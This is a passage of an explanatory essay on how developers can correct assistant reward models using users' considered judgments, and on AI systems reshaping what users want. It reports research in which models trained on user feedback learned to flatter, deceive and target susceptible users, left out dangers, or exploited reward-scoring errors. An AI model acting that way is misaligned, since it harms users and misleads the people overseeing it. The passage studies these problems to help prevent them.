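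The team has built a browser extension that reorders the feed by users' stated values. Ziv Epstein, the first author, warns that the extension could leave people seeing little beyond what matches their own tastes.

### From feeds to assistants

Chat assistants produce similar evidence. Users copy an answer or ask again, and some later say they regret sending a message the assistant wrote. OpenAI made much the same mistake as a feed designer when it treated early usage of its flattering GPT-4o update as a sign of quality. But the methods used for feeds are hard to apply to assistants.

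The biggest difference is that these models mostly deal with temptation, while the founder's problem is a mistaken belief. In the two-system model, users relying on system 2 know what a visit is worth and stay away if it is worth too little. A founder who believes the flattering review has no reason to stay away. They would read it to the end, continue after a break and come back next week for help with the launch, so every one of these tests would count the review as useful.

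How much people use an assistant is also harder to interpret than how much they use a feed. A feed that people stop visiting has probably failed them, but people may stop using an assistant because it has answered all their questions. The founder may never return if the frank review persuades them to drop the plan, but may have months of urgent questions after launching a bad business. A developer who treated return visits as a sign of usefulness would then reward the advice that led to the launch.

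Assistants also write a new answer for each person, while a feed shows the same post to thousands. A platform can compare many viewers and learn that a particular video is hard to stop watching. An assistant's developer has to group answers by features such as warmth or length, and may miss that a single sentence about prices changed how someone responded.

But people tell assistants what they want, which they can rarely do with a feed. A founder might write a standing instruction such as "be blunt about my plans" and then give a thumbs-up to every warm review. Like Beth's detour around the doughnut shop, the instruction is an attempt to control a weakness in advance. It is probably better evidence of what the founder wants than the thumbs-up, although they may have copied it from a list of popular prompts without much thought.

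A developer could also count how many people add such instructions after an update. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a similar test for feeds: if more users choose to add breaks, that would indicate that longer sessions are making users worse off. If many more users asked for bluntness soon after an update that raised thumbs-up ratings, the developer would have good reason to ask some of them to review the answers they had rated.

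## Turning the two judgments into a training signal

A developer who collects paired judgments will have far fewer of them than immediate ratings. An assistant can gather 100,000 quick choices between flattering and frank reviews in the time it takes to persuade 2,000 founders to reread both and choose again. The developer needs a way for the small set to change what a reward model learns from the large one. There are four main approaches, which can be combined:

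| Approach | What it requires | Where it fits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the immediate labels | A considered judgment of every comparison | A narrow subject where mistakes are costly | There are too few labels to train on |
| Learn a correction | Paired judgments, and scores for features that might explain the difference | An error with the same cause in many subjects | Nobody thought to score the feature responsible |
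| Limit a feature | A reliable score for that feature | A feature that hardly anyone wants to reward on reflection | The developer overrules people who do want it |
| Write a principle | A lesson that people can put into words | Varied cases that a model can judge | The model applies the principle badly |

### Replacing the labels

The simplest approach is to discard the immediate ratings and train on the considered judgments in the usual way. Liang and colleagues did this with hindsight ratings, which they kept cheap by using simulation. Considered judgments from real people cost about $5 each, which is affordable for a narrow subject, such as advice on whether to quit a job, or for a test set used to compare finished models.

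Adding a few considered judgments to a large set of immediate ratings barely changes the result. Suppose 62% of the 100,000 immediate ratings favour the flattering review, but only 44% of the 2,000 considered judgments do. In the combined data, the share is 61.6%. If the developer counts each considered judgment 50 times, so that both sets have equal weight, the share is still 53%. It falls below 50% only when each considered judgment counts more than 100 times, and even then it is about 6 points too high.

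### Learning a correction

A developer can instead learn how the two judgments differ and apply that difference to every answer. Suppose that founders' choices depend on two features, accuracy and flattery. The weights below are invented, and each feature stands for how much more of it the first answer has than the second:

score difference in the moment = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.9 × flattery

score difference on reflection = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × flattery

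Subtracting the first line from the second gives the correction:

correction = 0.3 × accuracy - 0.8 × flattery

A frank review might be one unit more accurate and one unit less flattering than a flattering review. In the moment, the score difference between them is 0.6 - 0.9 = -0.3, so founders choose the frank review 43% of the time. The correction adds 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, which raises the difference to 0.8 and the predicted share to 69%.

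In practice, this takes five steps.

1. Train a reward model on the immediate ratings as usual.
2. Score the suspected features in every answer in the paired set, probably with a language model.
3. Leave the reward model unchanged and find the correction weights that make the considered judgments most probable.
4. Test the corrected scores on pairs that played no part in the third step.
5. Add the correction to the reward model's scores when training the assistant.

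The correction needs little data because it has only two weights. If accuracy and flattery vary independently and typically differ by about one unit, 2,000 considered judgments are enough to estimate each weight to within about 0.1. A correction with dozens of overlapping features would need many more judgments.

The weights also help show whether reflection changed people's minds or only reduced the noise in their choices. If reflection only prevented random slips, people would choose more consistently and both weights would grow in roughly the same proportion. Here the weight on accuracy grows by half, while the weight on flattery falls by almost 90%.

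The correction fails if flattery is not among its features. The original reward model reads the whole text, so it can learn to reward flattery without anyone naming it. A correction that includes only accuracy can't undo that, even if it gets the 0.3 for accuracy exactly right:

| First answer compared with the second | Chosen in the moment | Chosen on reflection | Predicted with the full correction | Predicted with an accuracy-only correction |
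|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit more accurate, one unit less flattering | 43% | 69% | 69% | 50% |
| Equally accurate, one unit more flattering | 71% | 52% | 52% | 71% |

A missing feature can also make the correction harmful. Suppose that in the paired set, every review that is one unit more accurate is also one unit less flattering. The accuracy-only correction then attributes the whole change of 1.1 to accuracy and predicts the choices in this set perfectly. But it also predicts that 93% of founders will choose a review that is one unit more accurate and one unit more flattering. The true share on reflection is 73%, so the uncorrected model's prediction of 82% is closer. The paired set should therefore include some warm reviews that are accurate and some blunt ones that are wrong.

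Adding named features to a reward model isn't enough to correct it. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added answer length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt to models that predict people's choices. Scores rose from below 0.74 to as high as 0.84 on a common measure of how well a model separates preferred answers from rejected ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models became better at predicting the labels people had already given. If those labels reward flattery, a flattery feature will help the model reward flattery more precisely, unless the feature's weight comes from considered judgments.

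### How much the cheap ratings add

Sometimes a developer only wants to know an average, such as the share of founders who prefer flattery on reflection. Suppose that the 2,000 paired cases are a random sample of the same kinds of cases as the 100,000 immediate ratings. In the pairs, 61% of founders chose the flattering review at first and 44% chose it on reflection. The developer can apply that drop to the large set:

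corrected share = 62% + (44% - 61%) = 45%

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) developed this method for scientists who have many machine predictions but few careful measurements. They use the measurements to find out how far off the predictions are, then adjust for the error. Here the immediate ratings replace the predictions. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that bad predictions don't bias the result, but they don't make it more precise either.

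The immediate ratings add surprisingly little precision in this example. If a quarter of the pairs disagree, 420 founders switched away from flattery and 80 switched towards it. The margin of error for the corrected share, at 95% confidence, is then about 2.1 points:

1.96 × √((0.25 - 0.17²)/2,000 + (0.62 × 0.38)/100,000) ≈ 0.021

The first term under the square root is the uncertainty about how much founders change their minds, and the second is the uncertainty about the immediate share. The second term is tiny because 100,000 ratings measure the immediate share very well. Only the 2,000 pairs show how much founders change their minds, so they determine almost all of the margin. The considered judgments alone would give 44% with a margin of 2.2 points.

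Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, improved the method by letting the cheap data count for less when they are less informative:

tuned share = 44% + λ × (62% - 61%)

Setting λ to 1 gives the previous estimate, and setting it to 0 ignores the large set. The best value depends mainly on how closely the two judgments go together, and here it is about 0.54:

| Data used | Estimated share who prefer flattery on reflection | Margin of error |
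|---|---|---|
| 100,000 immediate ratings | 62% | 0.3 points |
| 2,000 considered judgments | 44% | 2.2 points |
| Both, with λ = 1 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| Both, with λ = 0.54 | 44.5% | 1.8 points |

The first row has by far the smallest margin but the worst estimate, because its margin covers only random error. The tuned estimate is about as precise as one from 2,800 considered judgments alone. The 100,000 ratings therefore add as much precision as about 800 extra considered judgments, which would cost $4,000 at $5 each. Even with ten million immediate ratings, the margin would still be 1.8 points.

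Immediate ratings are more useful when they rarely need correcting. If the two judgments disagreed in only 5% of pairs, with equal numbers switching each way, the margin of error would be about 1 point. This may be the case for recipe conversions. For business plans, a 17-point change means at least 17% of founders switched, so their immediate ratings must be poor predictors of individual considered judgments.

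A developer may do better by training a model to predict considered judgments from the immediate rating and the text of both reviews. In the example, immediate judgments have a correlation of 0.54 with considered ones. Predictions with a correlation of 0.8 would cut the margin to about 1.3 points. But if the developer trains the model on the 2,000 pairs and measures its errors on the same pairs, the errors will look too small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* warns that the resulting margins are too narrow. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) avoid this by splitting the pairs into groups and predicting each group with a model trained on the others. They found this more precise than permanently setting aside part of the data for training.

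Before starting, the developer should also work out how many considered judgments to buy. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for this and warns that treating predictions as careful measurements leads people to plan samples that are too small. In this example, halving the margin of error would take about four times as many pairs and cost $40,000 instead of $10,000.

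The same idea can help fit a reward model. Angelopoulos and colleagues apply it to the penalty that a model pays for poor predictions:

corrected penalty = penalty on considered judgments + λ × (penalty on the large set - penalty on the pairs' immediate ratings)

On average, the last two terms cancel, so the immediate ratings reduce random error without adding their bias. The theory covers weighted sums of features, such as the one for accuracy and flattery. It doesn't automatically extend to a neural network with billions of parameters, which is one reason to use a few features to correct a finished reward model instead.

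All these methods treat considered judgments as correct. If the developer showed founders criticisms of only the flattering review, the correction would spread the resulting bias across all 100,000 ratings.

### Choosing which cases to send for reflection

A random sample is the safest choice for estimating an average, but most of the budget then goes to requests where reflection changes nothing. The developer can sample more heavily from topics where people are likely to change their minds, as long as they adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling.

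Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 ratings concern personal advice and the rest concern practical tasks. Reflection lowers the share of people who prefer flattery by 40 points for advice and doesn't change it for practical tasks, so the overall drop is 4 points. The developer sends 1,100 advice cases and 900 practical ones for reflection, which is 11% of the advice cases and 1% of the practical ones. A simple average over these 2,000 cases would give a drop of 22 points. To get the correct figure of 4 points, the developer must therefore give each practical case eleven times the weight of each advice case.

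Developers who want to collect fewer labels often ask people only about the comparisons where the reward model's prediction is least certain. Oprea and Bâra describe broader research on selecting the most informative comparisons. But uncertainty is a poor guide to systematic error, because a reward model's prediction can be both confident and wrong. With the weights above, if two answers are equally accurate but one is three units more flattering, the model predicts that 94% of people will choose the more flattering one, while only 57% would on reflection. A developer who asked only about uncertain comparisons would never ask about this one.

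Comparisons in which the suspected feature makes a large difference are more useful. Comparing two reviews that identify the same flaws, one warmly and one coldly, shows how much people care about tone. A pair in which the more flattering review is also more accurate helps separate the weight people give to flattery from the weight they give to accuracy. More of the budget should also go to errors with higher stakes, such as one in advice about remortgaging a house rather than one in a birthday poem, even if people change their minds equally often about both.

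Part of the budget, perhaps a quarter, should still go to cases chosen at random. The developer can target only errors that someone already suspects, and a random sample might show that people also change their minds about long answers or confident ones.

### Writing the lesson down as a principle

A developer who reads the cases in which founders changed their minds may find a lesson that nobody had quantified. For example, the developer might notice that most of the plans in the 420 switches away from flattery had a flaw the founder could still fix. The developer could then write the rule "If a plan has a fixable flaw, prefer the answer that points it out" and ask a language model to apply it when labeling new comparisons.

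A principle can apply to cases that no founder has rated, but it may distort what founders meant. The developer should test it on paired cases that weren't used to write it. In the budget example, immediate ratings match considered judgments 75% of the time, so labels from the principle need to match them more often than that. If 11% of considered judgments are random mistakes, even a perfect labeller would match only 89% of them.

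Developers already train models on written principles, some of which refer to what users would want on reflection. In January 2026, Anthropic published one set, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which says that Claude should avoid sycophancy and shouldn't encourage people to rely on it against their interests. The constitution defines acceptable reliance as the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. It also asks Claude to give weight to users' "long-term flourishing" without being paternalistic.

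OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a comparable public document. Under the October 2025 version, the assistant should help with users' "long-term goals" but not pursue goals that users haven't given it. It may politely push back against a request that "runs counter to the user's best interests", but should respect the user's final decision.

OpenAI has revised the document since then, including on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a new structure based on five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of them is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many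 of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Labels for reviews could have the same problem, because almost any principle will favour a kind, accurate review over a cruel, mistaken one.

Both companies have disclosed some of how they use these documents in training. Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution* that it uses the constitution at several stages of training, and that Claude uses it to produce training data, including "rankings of possible responses". Reward models can learn from such rankings, so the phrase about reflection may affect training even if no user has reflected on anything. Anthropic doesn't report in that announcement how much of the training data comes from these rankings, or whether it compares them with users' own considered judgments.

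OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target for training and evaluation, but not a full account of how the company trains models. OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", and admits that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures measure whether models follow OpenAI's principles, not whether users endorse the answers later. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters, adds that current models don't yet fully reflect the October 2026 version of the Model Spec and that OpenAI is exploring new training methods.

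### Limiting how much a feature can count

A model that uses a principle to label answers may still reward what the principle forbids. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues found an example when they turned Claude's constitution into a reward made of separate, readable parts (*From Constitutions to Control*, 2026).

The researchers had a language model convert the constitution into 329 specific behaviours, such as overstating certainty or giving feedback that is too harsh. In their experiments, they used the 89 behaviours that varied enough between answers to be informative or that they wanted to adjust. Three smaller open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored answers on these behaviours and ranked the same answers by how well they fitted the full constitution. The researchers then found the weights for the behaviour scores that best reproduced each model's rankings. An answer's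 reward was the weighted sum of its scores.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy in the Gemma-based reward was positive. It was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The researchers could see and change Gemma's positive weight, whereas in an ordinary reward model the mistake would have been hidden among billions of parameters.

To measure sycophancy, a grading model removed the user's opinion from the prompt, obtained a new answer and checked whether the assistant's verdict had changed. Counting compliments alone would be misleading, because a good poem deserves praise. Separating deserved praise from praise that depends on the user's opinion would also help with the founder's reviews. A founder may reasonably want a warm tone, and the developer can reward that while penalising a verdict that improves only because the founder likes the plan.

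Gaebler and colleagues increased the penalty on sycophancy, used the new reward to select the best answers from a fixed set, and trained the models to imitate them. They then asked the models to rate texts out of five after users had said they liked or disliked the texts. Stronger penalties greatly reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The training examples were poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement carried over to arguments. The models remained somewhat sensitive to the user's opinion, partly because the grading model made mistakes.

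As a more general safeguard, the researchers also tried requiring the weight on every desirable behaviour to be zero or positive, and the weight on every undesirable one to be zero or negative, except for two items about political arguments. The rankings could still determine how much each of these behaviours mattered, but not whether it raised or lowered the reward. The results were similar to those without the constraint.

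A limited list of features can also keep out biases that nobody has corrected. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour recommending stereotypically female jobs to women and male jobs to men. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to GPT-OSS during training, and it also appeared in the model's film recommendations. With the rubric-based rewards, GPT-OSS's recommendations changed little as the researchers added more bias. The rubric could record that a model treated men and women differently, but not which of them it favoured, so it could not directly reward stereotypes. The sign constraints made little difference here.

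These experiments used AI rankings, so they don't show that the adjusted models give answers people would prefer on reflection. But a developer could apply the same method to paired judgments, using a principle to set the sign of each weight and considered judgments to set its size. In the earlier example, setting the weight on flattery to zero in the immediate score would raise the frank review's predicted share from 43% to 65%, close to the 69% that founders choose on reflection. When the developer knows which feature causes the problem, limiting that feature's weight can achieve most of the correction without paired data.

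The limit works less well when people disagree about the feature. If someone who needs encouragement before a speech would still put a weight of 0.5 on flattery after reflection, setting the weight to zero would overrule them. The developer could use paired judgments to set different limits for speeches and business plans.

Changing one weight can affect other behaviour. When Gaebler and colleagues increased the reward for fulfilling requests, the models became more helpful but also more willing to help with harmful requests. Penalising sycophancy might make reviews needlessly harsh, so the developer needs to measure harshness as well.

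### Over-optimising the corrected reward

A corrected reward is still an estimate of what people would prefer, and a model trained hard enough to maximise it may learn to exploit its remaining errors. Suppose that immediate ratings also give confident wording a weight of 0.5, that considered judgments give it a weight of -0.3 because it hides uncertainty, and that the correction doesn't include confidence.

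Early in training, the model's reviews become one unit more accurate and one unit more confident. The corrected reward rises by 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. The score people would give on reflection also rises, by 0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6, so the reviews have improved. The model then runs out of ways to be more accurate, but it can still easily sound more confident by deleting words such as "probably". After three more units of confidence, the corrected reward has risen by 2.9 in total, while the score on reflection is 0.3 lower than before training.

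Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge this danger. A model may replace the behaviours they penalise with one missing from their rubric. It can also exploit scoring errors, because even a large penalty won't stop flattery that the grading model overlooks. Averaging several gradings of each answer reduces random errors, but not errors that all the gradings share. Their experiments selected answers from fixed sets, so they don't show what would happen in full reinforcement learning, where a model keeps producing new answers and learning from the rewards.

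Developers can limit how far training moves the assistant from its starting point, or use several reward models and distrust answers on which their scores differ widely. Oprea and Bâra note that combining reward models makes them more robust but leaves weaknesses that training can exploit. The models may share an error if they all learned from the same immediate ratings.

Reward scores can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving, as Wu found with reward models trained on bad labels, so the developer needs new considered judgments of the answers the assistant now produces. For example, 500 founders could each compare a review from the latest version with one from an earlier version, think about both and choose the one they prefer. This would cost about $2,500 and give a margin of error of about 4 points.

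If the corrected reward has risen but only 42% of founders prefer the latest version to the earlier one on reflection, training has gone too far. The developer should return to the earlier version and look for what distinguishes the reviews that founders rejected. If the difference is confident wording, the developer can add that feature to the correction and refit it with the new comparisons included. The next check should use founders and business plans that were not used in this repair.

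## When the system shapes the judgment that corrects it

Suppose an assistant advises a founder for three months, and the developer then asks the founder to rate the advice on reflection. Advice A urges the founder to quit a steady job, put growth above everything else and drop the friends who ask awkward questions. Advice B helps the founder test the business idea at weekends. The founder's scores, out of ten, depend on which standards the founder uses:

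| Advice | By the founder's original standards | By the standards the advice leaves the founder with |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 6 |

A developer who trains on the later rating will reward A over B, 9 to 6, although the founder would have chosen B at the start, 6 to 2. Waiting longer gives the advice more time to change the founder. When users keep endorsing a false belief, someone can at least check the belief, but there may be no false belief to check here, because the founder may know exactly what they gave up and no longer mind.

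Monthly ratings don't solve the problem either, because which option leads depends on how many months are counted. If the founder's standards change after the first month, A is rated 2 that month and 9 in each later month, while B is rated 6 every month. B leads by 12 to 11 after two months, but A leads by 20 to 18 after three.

The same scores can also result from a good change. Suppose advice A instead gets the founder to interview customers. The founder expects to hate it and gives it a 2, then comes to enjoy understanding other people's problems and gives it a 9. Most people would call that learning, but a rule that uses only the scores treats both versions of A alike.

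### Evidence that AI changes what people want

In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of their choices. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect appeared both in people who had first chosen the AI and in people who hadn't.

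Some of this shift looks like learning. People who had wanted a human but got the AI found it more supportive than they had expected, while those who got the human they wanted were disappointed. The human was a stranger, though, so what they learned may not apply to friends.

Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The researchers assigned topics at random, and the preference for AI rose 11.6 points among people who discussed personal matters but fell 1.2 points among those who discussed impersonal ones.

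These are stated preferences, and nobody tracked whom the participants turned to. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the 981 were those who kept up with the tasks. Still, a developer who asked for ratings only at the end of the month would have collected them from people whose preferences had already moved towards AI.

### A model of changing standards

Reinforcement learning usually scores everything with one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replaced it with a family of functions, one for each state of mind a person could reach. A state of mind, written θ, includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the person may score the same action differently before and after the change. A developer then has to choose which θ to use when adding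 up the rewards (R) for each step t:

total by original standards = Σ R(step t, judged by θ at the start)

total by standards at the time = Σ R(step t, judged by θ at step t)

total by final standards = Σ R(step t, judged by θ at the end)

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at -100 the first time, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100 every time after that. The ratings add up to a positive total from the third step if each step is scored by his standards at the time, and from the first step if every step is scored by his final standards.

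Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified case with two sets of standards and an irreversible change. If the person's long-run average rating would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that maximises ratings as they come in will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead, and three months is enough in the founder's case.

Making the system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but can add others. Clickbait gets clicks now but reduces users' trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

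Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF similar to judging by the standards people end up with, because people rate an answer after reading it, when flattery or an authoritative tone may already have swayed them. Considered judgments come even later, which leaves more time for influence.

### Which standards should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find weaknesses in all of them. The table applies four of the basic ideas to the founder. It assumes that the founder's standards would have stayed the same without advice, and that the founder would rate getting no advice at 4 by the original standards and 5 by the changed ones.

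| Standard | Advice it favours | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | B | Charlie endorses his own unhealthy habits of thought, so a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging them, even though he would have come to question them |
| Final preferences | A | An AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he approves |
| Preferences the person would have had without the system | B | A gambler would have sunk further into addiction, so an assistant that helps them stop gets a bad score |
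| Agreement across all of them | B | Bob's two sets of standards conflict, so the AI may do nothing |

Serving a person's original preferences can even leave them in a life they hate. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there. Judging the system by the preferences he would have had without it gives the same result, because he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

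The agreement rule allows advice only if every standard the person could reach rates it at least as highly as no advice. Advice A fails because 2 is less than 4. Advice B passes because 6 is more than both 4 and 5. But if the changed founder considered weekend tests so timid that they rated no advice at 7, B would fail too, and the assistant would have to stay silent.

Real learning is the hardest case. The customer interviews have the same scores as the harmful version of A, so the founder's original preferences favour B over the interviews. So do the preferences the founder would have had without the assistant, because they would never have discovered that they enjoy interviewing. The agreement rule therefore forbids the interviews. Only the founder's final preferences favour them, but those also favour quitting the job and dropping the friends.

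The two cases differ in how the founder came to change. *Moral Change or Noise?* makes this point about people whose moral decisions shifted gradually over repeated sessions. A developer might reasonably ignore their later answers if they had stopped weighing all the information, but those answers would be better if they had worked out what mattered to them.

A developer can also ask founders in advance which changes they would welcome. One might say, "Teach me to enjoy talking to customers, but don't turn me against my friends." Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent such wishes. Reversing a change the founder asked for would be paternalistic, but people can't consent in advance to a change they can't imagine.

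### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing people's preferences, so developers should limit the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Their proposed system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over a whole course of interaction, subject to five constraints. One of them, reflective endorsement, scores the whole course from the person's final preference state:

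dissatisfaction with the whole course, judged by θ at the end ≤ a set tolerance

Dissatisfaction is high if the person, looking back, would have preferred an alternative that was readily available. On its own, this constraint would allow advice A, because the founder looks back on it with a 9. Stopping A therefore depends on the other four:

- Bounded influence: the person's preferences may not move too far from where they would have gone under a chosen baseline.
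- Epistemic integrity: the system may not be expected to increase errors in the factual beliefs behind those preferences.
- Inner coherence: the system may not cause too much conflict between the person's urges, goals, identity and values.
- Empowerment: the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep the person's options open.

Bounded influence is the most direct protection. Suppose the founder begins with a weight of 0.30 on growth, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over three months, the weight would rise to 0.35, 0.40 and 0.40 with a human mentor, but to 0.45, 0.65 and 0.80 with advice A. The monthly gaps between the two are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, which add up to 0.75, so a limit of 0.50 on the total would rule out A.

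The choice of baseline matters. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline in education, which allows for learning that a comparison with no help would penalise. They also admit that comparing people with how they would have developed alone works badly for problems such as addiction and discrimination. But a human baseline can also mislead, because if every mentor in the founder's industry recommends growth at any cost, advice A will look normal.

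The formula also has gaps. Kanwal and Tran add a second limit meant to cap how fast preferences change, but it caps their distance from the baseline at each moment, so a sudden jump can pass if it stays under the cap. Both limits compare average preferences. If the advice were equally likely to make the founder obsessed with growth or hostile to it, the average might not move.

A may also pass the remaining constraints. If the assistant says nothing false, A can satisfy epistemic integrity, and a founder who has dropped every doubting friend may feel little inner conflict. Kanwal and Tran leave the budgets, baselines and measures of preference for later work and report no experiments. They criticise the agreement rule because doing nothing always passes it, so it would probably often recommend inaction. Their own approach avoids this problem but requires someone to decide how much influence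 is too much.

### What models learned from simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, a model learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Safety training and filtering helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training models to be truthful can similarly reward deception that is harder to detect, without developers intending it.

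In one setting, which resembled hindsight ratings, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, decided, and rated later replies in light of how it went. Those who tried it had a good experience, so the models learned to leave out the dangers. Williams and colleagues called this setup unrealistic, but it illustrates how experience can fail to correct a rating if the harm comes after the rating is given.

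Later work found that models don't always single out susceptible users. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model on the reactions of simulated users, varying only the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. For every 10-percentage-point increase in that share, the models became 3 to 4 points more likely to side with posters whom the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong.

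The models could still tell these posters from blameless ones, but they endorsed both groups more often. Asking for honesty barely helped, since endorsement of posters in the wrong rose by 11 points when they asked the model to say if they were in the wrong and by 13 points when they made no request. When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the models mostly targeted validation-seekers instead, as in the earlier experiments.

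El and Zou (2025) found a related trade-off in *Moloch's Bargain* when models competed for simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and such behaviour appeared even when the models were told to stay truthful.

Simulated users may exaggerate these effects. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that they are more sycophantic than real people from their first reply, and that simulated conversations may drift further from human ones as they continue. None of these experiments trained a model on ratings from real people whose values it had changed. They make advice A plausible but don't show how often it would arise in practice.

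### Checking a corrected model

A developer who has corrected a reward model needs to know whether the new assistant serves founders better or just changes what they approve of. Several checks can help, but each misses some kind of influence:

| Check | What the developer does | Influence it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments before exposure | Records founders' aims and their ratings of sample advice before they use the assistant | Changes that other assistants had already caused |
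| A group that never used the system | Gives a random share of founders no assistant | Influence that reaches this group through other people, and large changes in a few users |
| Raters who did not see the conversation | Asks outsiders to judge founders' decisions from the facts and the founders' original aims | Views that the assistant has already spread to the raters, and costs that only the founder feels |
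| Delayed follow-up | Asks founders again weeks or months later | A lasting change in their standards |
| New domains | Tests subjects, countries and kinds of user that training left out | Influence that depends on a topic or cue missing from the tests |

Early judgments give the developer a baseline for later ones, as they did for Shi and colleagues. But asking people what they prefer can also shape their preferences, so the group without the assistant should answer the same questions.

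That group shows which changes would have happened anyway, but comparing averages can miss a small number of badly affected people. If the assistant moves 2% of founders by 5 points on a ten-point scale and leaves the rest alone, the average moves by only 0.1. If scores typically vary by about 2 points, the developer would need roughly 6,300 founders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Looking separately at the founders who changed most, and at those who seemed dependent or easily led at the start, is a better approach.

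A system can also influence people who don't use it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one person to a population. It describes how a system's recommendations can contaminate later training data, making people more alike and serving them worse. If founders who use the assistant persuade founders who don't, the two groups will look similar even though both have changed.

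Outside raters aren't swayed by the assistant's charm if they don't read the conversation. But their judgments are useful only if the developer acts on them. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users despite some expert testers' doubts about it, then committed to blocking releases over such concerns, even when tests with users look good.

Tests in new domains should measure both the assistant's behaviour and its effect on people, because a manipulative tactic may fail and a harmless-looking answer may still change someone's mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both in public policy, finance and health, with participants in the UK, the US and India. Tests should also include cases in which the assistant would be wrong to agree with the user. The main models that Zhang and colleagues trained became 6 to 25 points more likely to endorse people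 in the wrong, yet scored within about 4 points of the original model on a standard sycophancy test. OpenAI found that an assistant's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, so developers should test long-standing accounts as well as new ones.

### A delayed test of AI advice

In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people followed an AI's personal advice, but a delayed follow-up showed no lasting gains in well-being. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine versions of a single conversation with GPT-4o. Eight versions covered personal problems and varied whether the AI had extra safety instructions, gave concrete steps, and knew personal details about the user. In the ninth, the control group discussed hobbies.

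Participants answered questions about their well-being before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later. Straight after, people who had discussed personal problems scored 0.09 points lower than the control group on a combined measure of well-being. At the follow-up, the gap was 0.02 points, and the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero. A developer who had measured well-being only straight after the conversation would have concluded that the advice made people feel worse.

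Among people who got personal advice, those who followed it rated its benefit about 1 point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who didn't. The difference was almost identical in the control group, which got suggestions about hobbies (1.00 and 0.98 points). People who follow advice may simply be more inclined to report that it helped, so without the control group, the difference could have been mistaken for evidence that the personal advice worked.

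Following advice wasn't specific to personal problems either. In the control group, 59.5% reported following the advice, compared with 75.6% for personal advice. These high rates don't prove that people obey blindly. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified.

The same design could compare a corrected assistant with an uncorrected one. Luettgau and colleagues detected small differences between versions. When the AI knew personal details, 77.7% of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not, and their well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 points higher.

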